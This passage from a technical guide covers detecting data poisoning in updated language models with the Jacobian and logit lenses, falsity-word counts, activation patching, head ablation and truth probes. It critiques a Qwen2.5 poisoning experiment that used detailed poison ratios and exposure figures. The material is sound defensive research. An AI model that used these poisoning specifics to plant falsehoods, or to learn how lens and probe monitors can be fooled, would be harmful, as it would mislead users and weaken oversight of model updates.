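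lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ)))

A layer margin can use the scores before the softmax converts them into probabilities. If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

Fitting the lens requires the model's weights and some ordinary text, but no labels or list of facts. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Each sequence requires one backward pass (the calculation that training uses to find how each number affects the result) for every number in the hidden state. A model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state therefore requires about 4 million passes, although software can process many at once. Ten sequences, or about 41,000 passes, were enough to outperform the other two lenses, and more text improved the results only modestly. Once fitted, the lens requires one extra matrix multiplication per layer.

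Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six kinds of prompt in which the model must work out a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these words more reliably on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step factual questions and much larger on tasks such as rhyming and arithmetic in a fixed order. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", it showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively higher layers. *J-Space* found a similar improvement on the spider prompt, where "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24.

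The Jacobian lens has several limits that matter for monitoring. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the lens is at fault or those layers contain nothing the model could put into words. The lens also has only one direction per token, so it represents names that span more than one token, such as "Buenos Aires", poorly.

Recall of simple facts may partly bypass what the Jacobian lens measures. Gurnee and colleagues list one-step factual recall among the tasks that can run without the representations the lens picks out. When they removed the ten strongest of these lens directions at each token across a band of layers, scores on MMLU's multiple-choice questions barely changed. Scores on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell well below those of a smaller Claude model. So recalling a capital may not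 leave a clear trace in the lens, and whether it does may depend on how the question is asked.

In an independent test on GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019, the logit lens outperformed the Jacobian lens. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 on GPT-2 medium. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference.

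Gurnee and colleagues partly explain this in their appendix. They too found the Jacobian lens to be the worst of the three at predicting the next token, and they consider this an advantage because a lens that anticipates the output tends to hide the steps leading to it. In the GPT-2 test, the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting words one to five tokens ahead, which is harder to explain because that task is much closer to what its formula measures. GPT-2 may be an unfavourable case, because the logit lens works unusually well on it. Gurnee and colleagues also leave open whether small models have the same internal structure as the large ones they studied. Others have reproduced several of their findings on Qwen3.6 27B. An operator should first test the Jacobian lens on the model in question, using prompts whose intermediate step is known, and use the logit lens in the upper layers if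 the Jacobian lens does no better.

### Counting words such as "false"

A lens can also show whether the model treats a whole statement as false. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger fitted a Jacobian lens on the original Qwen3-8B, using only 24 short texts, and applied it to every fine-tuned version. At each token and layer, they counted how many of the lens's ten highest-scoring tokens were on a list of falsity words. The list had 15 English terms, such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", and 35 Chinese ones, because Qwen's middle layers produce both languages.

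They placed a statement in the model's instructions and took the reading just after it, before the model had written anything. Each fine-tuned model in this comparison had been trained on about 10,000 synthetic documents asserting one false fact. The figures are averages over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36.

| Model | Statement | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True fact | 0.007 |
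| Original | False fact | 0.534 |
| Fine-tuned on one false fact | The fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Fine-tuned on one false fact | False facts taught to the other models | 0.324 |

False facts give a higher reading than true ones in the original model. They also do so in a fine-tuned model, unless it was trained on them. A false fact it was trained on gives a reading as low as a true fact does in the original model.

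This suggests a check that an operator could run on suspicious claims. If the old model produces falsity words after "Marseille is the capital of France", and the new model produces them after other false statements but not after this one, the update has probably taught it that claim. Because the check covers a whole sentence, it would also suit claims that are hard to reduce to two short answers, such as the one about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires. But the operator still has to guess the false claim, and like the preference margin, the check cannot distinguish a planted falsehood from a legitimate correction.

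The other false statements are needed as controls because fine-tuning can lower the reading generally. In the table, it falls from 0.534 to 0.324 even for facts that the fine-tuned models never saw. Sutradhar and Roger also trained a model to accept any fact placed inside a special tag. For tagged false facts that were not in its training data, the reading was 0.013. On a separate set of false statements without the tag, that model and a further-trained version of it scored 0.31 to 0.34, compared with 1.74 for the original. An operator who looked at only one statement could easily mistake this general drop for evidence of a planted fact.

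It is also unclear how well the reading predicts what a model will do with a particular fact. Sutradhar and Roger tested each model on 80 false facts and counted how often it still asserted them after a user had objected twice. The original model did so in 0.6% of conversations and the tag-trained model in 47%, which fits their falsity readings. Within the tag-trained model, though, the reading did not predict which facts the model would defend, with an AUROC of 0.47 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUROC was 0.79 after further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for using tagged facts without mentioning the tag. The reading therefore seems more useful for comparing models than for ranking facts within one, at least until someone tests it on ordinary updates.

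### When the lens goes out of date

A Jacobian lens fitted on the old model describes how the old model's upper layers behaved. If an update changes those layers, the lens no longer describes how a middle layer affects the output. This limitation matters most for damage near the top of the model, which is where Churina and colleagues found that poisoning of Qwen2.5 mainly showed up. Applying the old lens to layer 20 of the new model would show roughly what the old upper layers would have produced from that hidden state. The margin could still show a preference for the correct answer while the new upper layers produced "Marseille" from the same state.

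The logit lens has no fitted parameters of its own, but it uses the model's output matrix and final normalisation, which an update can change. Reading the new hidden states once with the old output step and once with the new one would show how much of a change in the margin comes from the hidden states and how much from the output step.

Sutradhar and Roger checked whether their lens had gone out of date by fitting a new one on each fine-tuned checkpoint. The results did not change. Even with its own lens, no trained model's readings for true and false facts inside the tag differed by more than 0.004. This is reassuring for fine-tuning, but their tag-trained model used LoRA, and long continual pre-training that updates all the weights could change the layers more.

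A usable lens needs little text, so an operator can refit it periodically and keep the original for comparison. If the old lens shows a drop and the new one does not, the representation has probably shifted and the fact may be intact. If only the new lens shows a drop, the upper layers are the more likely place to look. A shift in representation can also make truth probes unreliable when they are carried over to a new checkpoint.

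### Testing what causes the answer

A lens reading is only a correlation. It can show that the hidden state at layer 30 leans towards "Marseille", but the model's answer may depend on something else. Testing for a cause requires changing something inside the model and seeing whether the answer changes.

**Activation patching** copies a hidden state from one checkpoint into another. Churina and colleagues run the same prompt through a clean checkpoint and a poisoned one. At a chosen layer, they replace the poisoned model's hidden state for the last prompt token with the clean model's, then run the poisoned model's remaining layers. They repeat this for each layer and for groups of three neighbouring layers.

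A fact counts as rescued if its preference margin was negative before the patch and is zero or higher afterwards. A change from −0.1 to 0 is a rescue, while a change from −6 to −1 is not, even though the second patch had a far larger effect. Any report of a rescue rate should therefore include the average gain in the margin.

If rescues peak at a late layer, that is only weak evidence that the model stores the fact there, because the hidden state at each layer contains the results of all the layers up to it. If the clean model retrieved "Paris" at layer 12, copying its state at layer 30 also copies "Paris". After the last layer, only the final normalisation and the output matrix remain, so if the update left those unchanged, a model patched at that point has to give the clean model's scores for the next token. Rescues should therefore become more common towards the top, wherever the damage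 is.

A failed rescue in an early layer is just as ambiguous. In "The capital of France is", the model may look up facts about France while processing the word "France" and copy them to "is" several layers later. A patch to "is" at an early layer leaves the poisoned state at "France" unchanged, and later layers can still copy the wrong capital from it. Churina and colleagues acknowledge that they intervened only at the last position. They treat their results as evidence about where the model expresses a belief and do not claim that those layers are necessary at every position.

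Patching other positions, especially the subject of the question, would help to separate these possibilities, as would patching in the opposite direction. If the poisoned model's state at layer 15 makes the clean model answer "Marseille", harmful information was already present by that layer. If it has no effect, the damage may lie in a higher layer or at another token. In both directions, the operator should also patch control facts that both checkpoints get right. If a patch breaks those too, the checkpoints' hidden states may have become too different to exchange, and the operator could learn little about the fact from a failed rescue.

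Patching a whole hidden state also transfers everything else in it. Gurnee and colleagues used a narrower intervention, exchanging only the strengths of two words' directions in the Jacobian lens. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step factual prompts, swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time on that model and 54% on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In a related test, swaps failed mostly when the original word was already weak in the lens, so a failed swap may only mean that the lens had the wrong direction for that concept.

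**Attention-head ablation** removes a component instead of replacing a hidden state. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Churina and colleagues set one head's output at the last prompt token to zero and measure how the preference margin changes. A fall means the head was raising the margin toward the true answer, and a rise means it was lowering it. For example, if zeroing one head in a poisoned model moved the margin from −1.2 to +0.3, that head was contributing to the false answer, possibly by carrying "Marseille" over from the word "France".

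But the head may only be passing on an error that arose elsewhere. Other heads may also perform the same function, so zeroing one may change little. Zero is also an unusual value for a head's output, so some of the effect may come from disrupting later layers. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts reduces this problem.

Repeating the intervention on random heads from the same layers shows how much of the effect is general disruption. Gurnee and colleagues included this control when they zeroed the 1% of heads that seemed to do most to spread the representations their lens picks out. The rate at which the model reported a concept they had inserted into its hidden states fell from 54% of trials to 9%, while zeroing the same number of random heads did not reduce it.

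In a model with 36 layers of 16 heads each, testing every head once takes 576 runs per prompt, and patching each layer takes another 36. A layer margin needs only one run, so it makes sense to save these tests for facts whose margins have already fallen.

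## A full run: false facts fed to Qwen2.5 models

Churina and colleagues used nearly all of these measurements in one experiment. They trained models from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open-weight family, on text about 52 facts, varied how much of it was false, and tracked the models' answers and margins across checkpoints. With enough false text, models of every size gave mostly false answers, and the margins reflected the change. This main result is believable, but several other claims are weaker than they look because some numbers in the paper's February 2026 version contradict each other and others lack a comparison with clean training.

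### The training text and the measures

The researchers began with 212 facts from general knowledge, mathematics, chemistry and translation. They wrote true and false versions of each in five styles, from social media posts to academic prose, and in the ten question formats of their watch list. This produced 147,884 items, or about 700 per fact. They lacked the computing power to train on all these items, so they picked 52 facts that kept the mix of subjects and formats.

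The experiment used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The training text contained only items about the chosen facts, and the poison ratio is the share of those items that state the false version. The ratios tested were 10%, 50%, 90% and 100%. At 10%, the text had nine statements that Paris is the capital of France for every one that named Marseille. At 100%, all of them named Marseille. Each run went through its text once, in about 12,000 steps.

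At 1,024 tokens per step, a run uses about 12 million tokens. That is very little for continual pre-training, but each fact, such as whether hockey players hit a puck or a ball, gets up to 240,000 tokens, roughly the length of two novels.

At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated the preference margin for every item and had the model write an answer. They labelled the answer correct if it matched the true answer, poisoned if it matched the false one, and ambiguous if it matched neither. They then used the logit lens, activation patching and head ablation to look for the layers responsible.

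### How many answers turned false

False answers became more common as the poison ratio rose. The table's ranges for written answers cover all four model sizes. Its margins are averages over the 52 facts, read at the end of training with the logit lens near the top of a 36-layer model.

| Poison ratio | Written answers that were false | Average margin near the top |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
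| 50% | 27–33% | about −1.5 |
| 90% | above 55% | about −4.5 |
| 100% | above 55% | about −7.3 |

The highest rate of false answers was about 64%, in the 7B model. Churina and colleagues write in the abstract that over 55% of responses flip when 50–100% of the statements about a fact are false, but their results support this only for 90% and 100%. At 50%, fewer than a third of the answers were false. The difference matters to operators because an update in which half the statements about a fact are false is more plausible than one in which nearly all of them are.

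The 50% row also shows why the average margin is a poor measure of how many facts have flipped. The average was negative, although most written answers were not false. A few very negative facts can pull an average below zero. At a ratio of 10%, the average was well above zero even though some facts had negative margins, so an operator who watched only the average would have missed those facts.

Typically, 25% to 35% of answers were ambiguous, whatever the ratio. Churina and colleagues take this stability as evidence that poisoning replaces a fact rather than just making the model less certain. The evidence isn't strong, because the ambiguous group includes evasions, off-topic text and malformed output as well as real indecision. The group can also stay the same size while its members change, for example if some correct answers become ambiguous while some ambiguous ones become false. The spread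 of probability over all possible answers would have been a better measure of uncertainty.

The paper prints the answers in all ten formats for only one fact, and they show how messy the labels can be. It reports that the model answered "puck" across formats before poisoning, but three of the ten answers were wrong. The model answered "no" when asked whether the object is a puck, chose "hockey stick" from a list that did not include it, and returned "The answer is 42" in JSON. At the checkpoint where the paper marks the answers as flipped, only five of the ten contained the word "ball". Four of the others described or named a disc, which fits a puck. Under the stated matching rule, none of the ten would count as poisoned, because even the clearest one continues past "ball" to talk about being obsessed with it. The labelling must have been looser than the rule, but a reader can't tell how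 loose.

### Whether the models simply learned the proportions

Excluding ambiguous answers, the share of false answers roughly matched the ratio in the training text. About 7–14% were false at a ratio of 10%, about 36–51% at 50%, and well over 70% at the two highest ratios. A simple explanation is that by the end of training, the models had largely learned how often each answer appeared in the text, and what they knew beforehand had little influence.

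Tian and Rizoiu's work on false capitals in Qwen2.5 models, the nearest thing to a replication, fits this explanation. They kept 465 true statements about each targeted country in the text and added between 100 and 1,000 false ones. With 100 added, 18% of the statements about a capital were false, and the 0.5B model gave the false capital 17% of the combined probability of the true and false capitals, on a per-token average. With 1,000 added, 68% of the statements were false, and the false capital's share was 61%. The 1.5B model's share rose from 43% with 500 false statements to 57% with 1,000. In the models trained on true capitals, the share stayed below 10%. With 500 false statements, slightly more than the 465 true ones, both models ranked the false capital above the true one in just over half of cases, and with 1,000 they did so in every case.

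The text in both experiments was almost entirely about the tested facts, so new statements could easily override what the model already knew. In an ordinary update that mentions the capital of France a handful of times, the model's existing preference should have much more influence. The proportions therefore can't be applied to a realistic update, but they suggest that an operator with access to the data should count true statements about a watched fact as well as false ones.

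The experiment also doesn't show whether the share or the number of false statements matters, because the two changed together. Moving from 10% to 50% gave the model five times as many false statements and removed almost half of the true ones. Separating the two effects would require holding the number of false statements fixed and varying the number of true ones. Tian and Rizoiu improved on this design by varying the number of false statements while keeping the true ones fixed, but the share of false statements still rose with their number.

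### The claim about minimal exposure

In an earlier workshop abstract, Churina and colleagues reported that flips occur "with minimal poisoned exposure". The 10% runs in the later paper do not support this. Ten per cent of about 700 items is about 70 false statements per fact, which is hardly minimal, and the models gave false answers only 5–9% of the time. Some of these answers may have had nothing to do with the poison. The paper does not report how often the same models give the same false answers after training on true statements alone, which we would need to know to tell.

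The workshop abstract also described truth probes, training with small added sets of weights, and tests of whether clean data could reverse a flip, but none of these appears in the later paper. They would have been useful to an operator, especially the reversal test, because a flip that training on clean data soon reverses is much less serious than one that lasts.

There is better support for the weaker claim that limited exposure shifts a model's probabilities without changing its answers. In one exploratory run, Tian and Rizoiu spread 999 false statements over the targeted countries. Neither the 0.5B nor the 1.5B model wrote a false capital in response to any of 55 prompts. But the probability of the false answer's first token was about 13% in both models, compared with 0.66% and 0.005% after clean training. The size of the increase is uncertain because the two kinds of training also differed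 in other ways. Still, an operator who checked the probabilities would have seen a change that didn't show in the answers.

### When the answers changed

Churina and colleagues found that preferences tended to stay level over several checkpoints and then change quickly, at both low and high poison ratios and in every model size. They compare this to a threshold, where false associations build up unnoticed until they are strong enough to dominate. If that is right, it limits how much warning a monitor can give.

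The change may look abrupt partly because the measure records only the sign of the margin. A fact whose margin falls steadily from 3 to −3 would appear stable and then suddenly wrong. A jump in the share of wrong preferences across all 52 facts is harder to explain this way, because many facts would have to cross zero at about the same time. But that could happen without any hidden threshold if their margins started at similar levels and fell at similar speeds. Plotting each fact's margin at closely spaced checkpoints would show which explanation is correct.

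With a poison ratio of 100%, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 steps. Churina and colleagues equate this with about 100,000 tokens and conclude that fairly limited exposure is enough. But 1,000 steps of 1,024 tokens each come to about a million tokens. Their figure could be right only if about nine-tenths of each step was padding, the filler that software adds to make short texts a standard length. Counting statements instead of tokens avoids this problem. A thousand steps is a twelfth of the run, so if the items were evenly spread, each model had by then been trained on about 60 false statements of each fact and no true ones.

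Concrete, widely known facts shifted the most, while specialised or time-specific ones stayed comparatively stable. In Peng, Wu and Chen's fine-tuning experiments, however, obscure facts were easier to corrupt. Peng, Wu and Chen counted wrong answers, whereas Churina and colleagues compared margins. A margin can also become very negative because the false answer is a common word, which has little to do with how well the model knew the fact. With only 52 facts in one study, this evidence doesn't justify dropping either kind of fact from a watch list.

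### Where in the model the change appeared

The logit lens showed that, at ratios of 50% and above, the average margin worsened mainly in the upper layers, between layers 25 and 36, and most at the end of that range. Individual facts varied a lot. The margin for cheetah over tiger stayed positive until about layer 26 and then fell sharply, while the margin for zebra over okapi had turned negative by layer 9. The zebra result means little, because layer 9 is only a quarter of the way up the model, where the logit lens is unreliable.

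The size of the change is also unclear from the text. In the fully poisoned run, the average top-layer margin fell by about 8, from about +0.5 to −7.3. Churina and colleagues report a drop of 16 for this average and 8 for the cheetah, so they seem to have swapped the two figures.

A more serious problem is that the starting value of +0.5 is low for facts as familiar as the capital of France. The run with 10% poison ended with averages of +3 to +4. The starting value is probably low because the "clean" checkpoint comes from step 100 of the poisoned run, after the model had begun training on false text. A comparison with the original model would probably have shown a larger drop. An operator can avoid this mistake by saving the old model's readings before the update begins.

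Patching also had its largest effects near the top, in layers 19–24 of the 0.5B model and layers 29–36 of the 3B model. Replacing three neighbouring layers was not reliably better than replacing the best single layer. The average gain in the margin reached about 2.0 in the smaller model and 4.3 in the larger one. These results agree with the lens readings, but they are not independent evidence that the damage began near the top, because a patch there tends to work wherever the damage began.

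The rescue rate is harder to interpret. It is "up to 56.8%" in the abstract, but in the body, the sentence about single-layer patching breaks off after "33.3", apparently because a stray percent sign made the typesetting software ignore the rest of the line. Only facts with negative margins can be rescued, so both rates are based on fewer than 52 facts, and chance alone could move either by about 15 percentage points.

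Even 56.8% is surprisingly low, because a patch at the last layer should restore nearly every one-token answer that the clean checkpoint got right. Either training had considerably changed the model's output step, or the clean checkpoint preferred the false answer for many facts. The second explanation would fit if the researchers also took their clean states from step 100.

The paper reports that strongly poisoned facts were harder to rescue, based on the correlation between a fact's margin before patching and its gain from the patch. This was −0.58 in the 0.5B model and −0.74 in the 3B model. If the margin is the true answer's score minus the false one's, as it is elsewhere in the paper, these correlations mean the opposite, that facts with more negative margins tended to gain more. A negative correlation would arise almost automatically. For example, if the patch brought every fact to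 a margin of +2, a fact that started at −6 would gain 8, and one that started at −1 would gain only 3. Strongly poisoned facts may still be less likely to reach a margin of zero, but the correlation doesn't show this.

The head ablation results were less uniform. In the 3B model, the heads with the largest effects were mostly in the later layers. In the 0.5B model, some were much earlier, including in layer 1. Only a few heads had large effects in either model, but models of this size have hundreds of heads, and a few will stand out by chance on any set of 52 prompts. The finding would be more convincing if the same heads also stood out on facts that the researchers had not used to find them.

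### False explanations and Russian questions

To test whether the change extended beyond a single word, Churina and colleagues asked the models to justify false answers. Up to about step 300, the models often produced fluent explanations. One explanation for giving helium's atomic number as 4 was that helium has four protons (it has two). After step 1,000, the explanations deteriorated into repeated text and fragments. When prompted to justify Marseille as the capital of France, a 3B model near the end of training produced text about planning a long weekend there, including a question about where to find good bouillabaisse. Responses to prompts for step-by-step reasoning deteriorated in the same way.

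The researchers conclude that the false fact survived after the model had lost the ability to explain it. But the prompt supplied the false answer, so its survival is not evidence of what the model preferred. An unpoisoned model might also defend a false answer if told to.

The timing is also less clear-cut than they describe. Two of their five examples of broken explanations come from step 300, including one that repeats "5 × 6 = 25" over and over. Another comes from a 7B model trained on only 10% poison and 90% true text, which still fell into repeating "estivation", the false answer for the long sleep of animals in winter. This suggests that the breakdown came mostly from long training on a small set of repetitive texts. Many of those texts were in the style of social media posts, and the questions about bouillabaisse read like such a post.

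The Russian results are more useful for a monitor. A native speaker translated the questions and checked that they had the same meaning. As training went on, the share of correct answers fell in both languages. In English the models increasingly gave the planted answer, while in Russian their answers more often became ambiguous. So the false version transferred only partly from the English training text to Russian.

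An operator whose users write in several languages therefore can't assume that a flip in one language will appear in the others, or that a fact is safe because the model rarely gives the planted answer in Russian. The false facts may not have caused the loss of correct Russian answers. Long training on narrow English text could by itself make a model worse at Russian, and a run on true English statements would have shown by how much.

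### Whether general ability survived

Churina and colleagues state in the abstract that misinformation can overwrite specific facts "without degrading overall performance". They also report that it severely damaged common-sense reasoning, measured with HellaSwag. These claims are hard to reconcile, and the scores support neither very well. Each HellaSwag passage has four possible endings, so guessing would score 0.25.

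| Training text | 3B average | 3B lowest | 7B average | 7B lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.529 | – | 0.579 | – |
| Clean | – | about 0.36 | not reported | not reported |
| 10% poison | 0.379 | 0.363 | 0.314 | 0.296 |
| 50% poison | 0.367 | 0.353 | 0.309 | 0.297 |
| 90% poison | 0.396 | 0.355 | 0.319 | 0.258 |
| 100% poison | 0.408 | 0.362 | 0.365 | 0.290 |

The averages and lowest scores are over the checkpoints of each run. The poisoned models clearly got worse, but so did the 3B model trained the same way on clean text, which lost 0.15 to 0.17 by the later checkpoints. The poisoned 3B models lost 0.12 to 0.16 on average and up to 0.18 at their lowest points. Churina and colleagues call the clean model's loss modest and the poisoned models' loss severe, although the two losses are about the same.

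The 3B and 7B models with 100% poison had higher average scores than those with 10%, the opposite of what one would expect if falsehoods had caused the damage. The comparison is rough, because the runs with more poison seem to include earlier checkpoints, from before most of the damage. But nothing in the table suggests that replacing true statements with false ones made HellaSwag scores worse. Tian and Rizoiu found much the same with MMLU, where most of the loss also appeared after training on true capitals.

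The 7B models lost more, between 0.21 and 0.27 on average. Without a clean 7B run, one can't tell whether the larger model was more sensitive to false statements or to this kind of training.

The statistics make the HellaSwag result look more certain than it is. Churina and colleagues compared the scores of seven or eight checkpoints with the original model's score and treated the checkpoints as independent samples. But checkpoints from one run share almost all of their training and resemble each other closely. This produces enormous effect sizes, including one of −45, when researchers usually call 0.8 large. The tests show that training changed the scores, but not that the poison caused the change or how much the result would vary if someone repeated the run.

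The reported stability of truthfulness and alignment is even less informative. The two tests were TruthfulQA and HH-RLHF, a set of paired assistant replies in which human raters preferred one reply to the other. On HH-RLHF, the original models scored 0.487 and 0.489, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. On TruthfulQA, they scored 0.242 and 0.258. In the usual version of that test, the model picks the one true answer from about five options, and guessing scores a little over 0.2. A model that starts close to guessing has hardly any ability to lose, so its score would stay stable whether or not the update did harm.

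Churina and colleagues also write that the changes on these two tests were not significant in six of eight conditions. That is correct for TruthfulQA, but on HH-RLHF six of the eight changes were significant at the 5% level. Most of these were tiny. For example, the 7B model's score with 10% poison fell from 0.489 to 0.484.

The researchers found one apparent improvement, on a formal logic test called BBEH Logic. The poisoned 7B models averaged between 0.73 and 0.81, up from 0.472 for the original, and the researchers suggest that poisoning reduces interference from the meaning of the words. But the original 3B model scored 0.860, and it's odd for a model to do so much worse than a smaller one from the same family. A problem with how the original 7B model formatted its answers, or how the software scored them, seems a more likely explanation than a benefit from false facts. The clean run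 can't rule out such a problem because it used a 3B model, and the poisoned 3B models didn't improve either.

The security results raise a similar question. Garak is a tool that sends a model many kinds of adversarial prompts and records how often the model's replies pass. Churina and colleagues report that fully poisoned models became more vulnerable and list the three kinds of prompt with the largest declines, but their table shows that pass rates rose for all three. For prompts that try to get the model to write malware, the 3B model's pass rate rose from 0.129 to 0.867.

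If passing means resisting the attack, the models became safer on the three examples the researchers chose, which is the opposite of what the examples were meant to show. That may be a sign of general damage, because a model that answers every prompt with text about hockey will not write working malware. The results are mixed, though, because other pass rates fell. The rate for DAN prompts, which ask the model to play a character without rules, fell from 0.239 to 0.038.

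### What the design leaves untested

This experiment is a poor illustration of the paper's conclusion that such rewrites evade standard tests of a model's output and that developers should therefore monitor its internals. By the end of the heavily poisoned runs, more than half of the written answers were false, so an ordinary quiz on the same 52 facts would have revealed the problem. HellaSwag scores had also fallen far enough to stop most releases. The margins and lens readings were consistent with the damage, but the study never shows them detecting anything that the answers didn't reveal.

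A real update would also mix the false statements with much more text. The 12 million tokens of one run would make up about 0.12% of the data if they were mixed into 10 billion tokens of news and web pages. The other text would change the weights in many different ways, and some of it would mention Paris. The false statements might then move the margins much less, or the margins might vary so much for other reasons that a small shift would be hard to notice, but the experiment did not test either possibility.

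Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire study is the closer of the two to a realistic mixture. The 100 misleading passages made up 1.76% of the 256,000 tokens the model learned to predict, and the rest was the same background text that the control models received. The model still repeated the story about arson arrests in many of its answers. In a single run with 25 passages, or 0.44% of the tokens, it did so in 6 of 12 answers, compared with 1 of 12 for each control. But the small model had little firm knowledge of the event, so the study shows only that diluted text can teach a false claim, which is easier than replacing a fact the model knows well.

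An operator would also need to know how often margins turn negative when nothing is wrong. The clean 3B run could have shown this, but Churina and colleagues report its benchmark scores and not how the margins of the 52 facts moved, so the false-alarm rate is unknown for any threshold. The study also had no control facts, which would have shown how much of the fall in margins came from the whole model deteriorating.

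The monitor had two other advantages that an operator would not have. It compared the true answer with the exact false answer planted in the training text, and its questions closely resembled the training items. One of the hockey answers repeats a watch-list question nearly word for word before giving "ball", so the question probably appeared in the training text. A model can learn to complete a familiar question without using the false fact anywhere else. Questions worded differently from anything in the training text, or tasks that depend on the fact without naming it, would have been a harder test and a better guide to what users would encounter.

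Finally, the researchers did not set an alarm in advance and measure how many steps before the first wrong answer it went off. They saved both kinds of reading at each checkpoint, so their data may allow a rough estimate of this lead time, but they do not report one.

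## Training truth probes and keeping them valid after an update

A truth probe is a classifier that converts a model's hidden state for a statement into a probability that the statement is true. The preference margin compares two answers to the same question, but a probe scores one whole statement at a time, so it can handle claims such as the one about arson arrests, as the count of falsity words can. However, an operator trains a probe on one version of a model, and an update can change the model's hidden states without changing its factual knowledge. If an old probe gives a different reading after an update, the operator has to work out whether that knowledge has changed or only the way the model represents it.

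### How a truth probe works

Building a probe takes four steps:

1. Write a few hundred statements whose truth nobody disputes, half of them true and half false, such as "The city of Surat is in India" and "The city of Surat is in Peru".
2. Run each statement through the model and save the hidden state of its last token at one layer. At that token, the model has processed the whole statement.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the true or false label from the hidden state.
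4. Test the probe on topics that were not in its training statements, and repeat for other layers to find the one where it works best.

The probe computes

p(true) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where h is the hidden state, w is a list with one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The sum w · h + b is the log-odds that the statement is true, and σ converts it into a probability. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, often called the truth direction. The further a state lies along it, the higher the probe's score. A simpler method skips the regression and sets w to the average hidden state of the true statements minus the average for the false ones.

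In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found evidence that truth directions emerge as models get larger, and that in larger models they apply across a wider range of topics and sentence structures. Testing on new topics matters because a probe trained only on statements about cities may detect something specific to cities instead of truth. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) trained probes on five topics and tested them on a sixth. With the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the held-out topic ranged from 77% for general facts to 97% for animal classes.

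To monitor a fact pair, the operator runs both statements through the old model and then through the new one. The probe margin is the log-odds of the true statement minus that of the false one:

(w · h_true + b) − (w · h_false + b) = w · (h_true − h_false)

Suppose the probe assigns a probability of 0.95 to the old model's state for "The capital of France is Paris" and 0.05 to its state for "The capital of France is Marseille". The probe margin is 5.9. If the probe assigns 0.30 and 0.80 to the new model's states, the margin is −2.2, and the probe rates the false statement as more likely to be true.

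The margin is safer than either score alone because b cancels, as does any shift that affects both statements equally. If an update raised both of the original log-odds by 3, the probe would give the Marseille statement a 0.51 probability of being true, but the margin would still be 5.9. An update can also rotate or stretch the space of hidden states, however, and the margin does not correct for those changes.

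### What a probe may measure instead of truth

A probe can be highly accurate without measuring truth. The statements used to train it have to be uncontroversial. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that many other properties coincide with truth on such statements, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most Westerners. A probe that had learned one of these properties would do just as well in testing.

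Negated statements are a good test of truth probes. Herrmann and Levinstein examined a well-known type of probe whose training set contained statements like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated statements to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negations.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a similar failure in the base versions of two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5. Probes trained on plain statements about cities mostly ranked false negated statements above true ones, with AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16. The probes seem to have measured whether the city and the country belong together, ignoring the word "not". After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example conversations, new probes trained the same way reached about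 0.69 and 0.98. An operator who retrained probes this way could have seen the reading for "The city of Bokaro is not in China" reverse, although no fact about Bokaro had changed. The remedy is to include negations in the training set. Probes that Laubrock trained on negated statements separated true from false almost perfectly in all six base models.

Most probes also classify statements only as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found that such probes often give confident scores to statements about things that don't exist, which are neither true nor false. A probe might score a statement about a drug that the old model had never encountered with similar confidence, and a later reversal of that score would be meaningless. This is another reason to monitor only facts that the old model knows.

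A probe's success may also depend on how familiar the wording is to the model. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish, and trained and tested probes on the altered text in ten models. On simple statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B began with AUROCs of at least 0.96, but they separated true from false statements less well as the wording became less probable to the model. Translation markedly reduced separation even though it did not make the text measurably less probable. Separation fell about as fast on questions the model answered correctly as on the full set.

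Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is brittle. Some of the alterations may instead have made the statements hard to understand, since a few typos in a city's name can leave it unclear which city is meant. Either way, an update can make some phrasings more familiar and others less so, which may change a probe's reading. Repeating a falsehood also makes its wording more familiar. The operator can guard against this by training the probe on true statements in unusual wording and false ones in common wording, and by using several phrasings of each watched fact.

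Whether such a reading amounts to a belief is partly a philosophical question. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. *Accuracy* means that the readings are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. *Coherence* means that they are logically consistent and hold up under rewording, so that a high score for "Paris is in France" goes with a low score for "Paris is not in France". *Uniformity* means that the same probe works across subjects. *Use* means that the representation guides what the model writes. The failures on negation and rewording are failures of coherence. Du and colleagues found some evidence of use, because they could push a model's answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE", or the reverse, by adding or subtracting the truth direction. In the base Llama model, this produced 61% to 83% of the largest possible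 shift. An operator doesn't need to settle whether models have beliefs, but a probe that fails these standards is a poor basis for stopping an update.

### Planted falsehoods that a probe scores as true

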